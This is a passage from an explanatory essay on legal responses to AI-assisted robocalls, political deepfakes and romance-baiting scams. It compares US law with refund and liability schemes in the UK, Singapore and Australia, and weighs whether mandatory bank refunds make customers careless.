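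The League says Kramer needed only 36 hours to create and send the calls, while the legal cases took years. Even a well-written law would have done little for voters who heard the message two days before the election. Such a law is useful mainly because it deters the phone companies and consultants who would have to help with the next round of calls.

### Texts, bots and the right to lie

The ruling on AI voices doesn't apply to typed messages, so it doesn't cover the bots that texted voters before the 2026 midterms. Other parts of the Telephone Consumer Protection Act restrict automatic dialling equipment, but the Supreme Court defined that equipment narrowly in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). The national do-not-call list doesn't help the nurse either, because it covers sales calls but not political ones.

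Even for sales messages, the law on texts is unsettled. On 14 July 2026, a federal appeals court held that a text isn't a "telephone call" when someone sues over a breach of the do-not-call rules, according to Manatt's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not “Telephone Calls”*. NCLC's *Best Practices Today's Fast-Changing TCPA Environment* notes that the FCC has repeatedly taken the opposite view. Since a 2025 Supreme Court decision, lower courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation in such cases. That decision could also weaken the FCC's ruling on AI voices if a defendant challenged it.

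Some states have gone further. A California law that took effect in 2019 bans using a bot online to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A bot complies if it clearly discloses that it is a bot. More than 20 states have also passed laws on election deepfakes. These laws typically ban deceptive deepfakes close to an election or require them to be labeled.

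Laws on political deepfakes face a constitutional obstacle that fraud laws do not. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals. The leading opinion held that a statement doesn't lose free speech protection just because it is false, but accepted that governments can punish lies told to obtain money. Governments can therefore easily punish the fraudster for lying to the widower, but mostly can't punish a candidate for lying to the nurse.

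A federal judge applied similar reasoning in October 2024, when he blocked most of a new California law against deceptive election deepfakes. The challenger had made a parody video of Kamala Harris. The judge was concerned that the law would also suppress satire and criticism, and that a government could abuse it. Lawmakers have more room to require disclosure, or to ban lies about when and how to vote, than to forbid misleading arguments, and a law against one-sided persuasion would cover most campaign leaflets.

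### Who bears the loss

*Scams in the US are at a record high* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026) reports on an investigation by the Associated Press and the television programme FRONTLINE. One victim, Simon, went looking for company online after losing his wife of 43 years. Over the next few months, a woman who called herself Emily stole $800,000 from him. He still had to repay $185,000 in loans and pay tens of thousands of dollars in tax on money he had withdrawn for her. The reporters traced his money to a compound in Myanmar and found hundreds of pages of his conversations with Emily, but he has recovered nothing.

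The reporters interviewed 58 American victims, who had each lost between several thousand dollars and $4 million. Only one got any money back, through a settlement with her bank. These victims aren't a random sample, so the recovery rate among all victims may be different. American law leaves such people with little to claim, because banks generally have to refund a payment that a thief makes without the customer's permission, but not one that the customer was tricked into making.

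Taxes can add to the loss. Mendoza and colleagues describe a retired nurse, Susan Bivins, who emptied her retirement accounts and sent more than $200,000 to a man posing as a federal agent. She owed $80,000 in tax on the withdrawals, and she sold her home. Before 2018, victims could sometimes deduct stolen money from their taxable income. A change in the law ended this for many common scams, and Congress made the change permanent in 2025. The Tax Relief for Fraud Victims Act, which was before Congress in September 2026, would restore the deduction.

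The UK puts much more of the cost on payment firms. Since 7 October 2024, they have had to reimburse most people who were tricked into making a bank transfer. When the rules took effect, a victim could recover up to £85,000, split equally between the firm that sent the money and the firm that received it. A firm could deduct up to £100 and refuse grossly negligent customers, but it could do neither if the customer was too vulnerable to protect themselves from the scam.

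Even these rules might not help the widower, because they cover only transfers between UK accounts. Victims of romance-baiting often move their savings to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange and pay a fake trading site from there. If he did the same, the rules would not cover the payment that reached the fraudsters.

Singapore divides responsibility between banks and telecoms companies. Its framework, in effect since December 2024, covers phishing in which a fraudster impersonates an organisation and steals the victim's login details. The bank pays if it failed in its duties, such as sending transaction alerts. If the bank met its duties but the telecoms company failed to block scam texts as required, the telecoms company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. The framework excludes payments that victims make themselves, so it would not help the widower.

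Australia's parliament passed a broader law in February 2025, covering banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms. These firms must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, and victims can seek compensation from a firm that fails to do so. The duties apply to an industry only once the government has designated it. Including platforms matters for romance-baiting because the fraudster meets the victim on a social media or dating site weeks before any payment goes through a bank. But victims have to show that a firm failed in its duties, while the British rules usually entitle them to a refund even if the bank did nothing wrong.

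### Do refunds make people careless?

Having to refund victims also gives banks a reason to prevent fraud. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank flags 1,000 payments of £5,000 as risky and 50 are fraudulent. Calls to all the customers cost £20 each, or £20,000 in total, and stop half of the frauds, which prevents £125,000 of losses. If customers bear all the losses, the bank spends £20,000 and saves nothing. If the bank has to refund half of each loss, the calls save it £62,500, which is more than they cost.

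Banks object that customers who expect a refund will take less care. On the same numbers, carelessness would have to double the number of frauds, from 50 to 100, before losses returned to their original level. That seems unlikely for romance-baiting. The widower believes in his friend and her investments, and someone who doesn't suspect fraud has little reason to think about refunds. Fear of loss also seems to protect people only weakly, since warnings about loss achieved so little in the experiment by Akesson and colleagues.

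The objection is stronger for purchases, where a buyer may suspect that a cheap laptop doesn't exist but order it anyway if the bank would cover the loss. A small deduction from each refund discourages this, though £100 matters little to someone who might lose thousands. Dishonest customers could also invent a scam and share the refund with an accomplice. A bank liable for every mistake may block more honest payments or close the accounts of customers it considers gullible.

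It is hard to tell whether the British refund rules reduce fraud. The share of losses that banks refund shows how victims fared, but not whether there were fewer of them. A simple comparison of fraud before and after October 2024 can't isolate the rules' effect, because UK banks gained the power to delay suspicious payments in the same month and fraudsters' use of AI has been growing. Comparing banks with each other would be more informative. All of them gained the power to delay payments, but the refund rules required much less change from banks that were already refunding most victims voluntarily. If the rules reduce fraud, it should have fallen more at banks that used to refund few victims.
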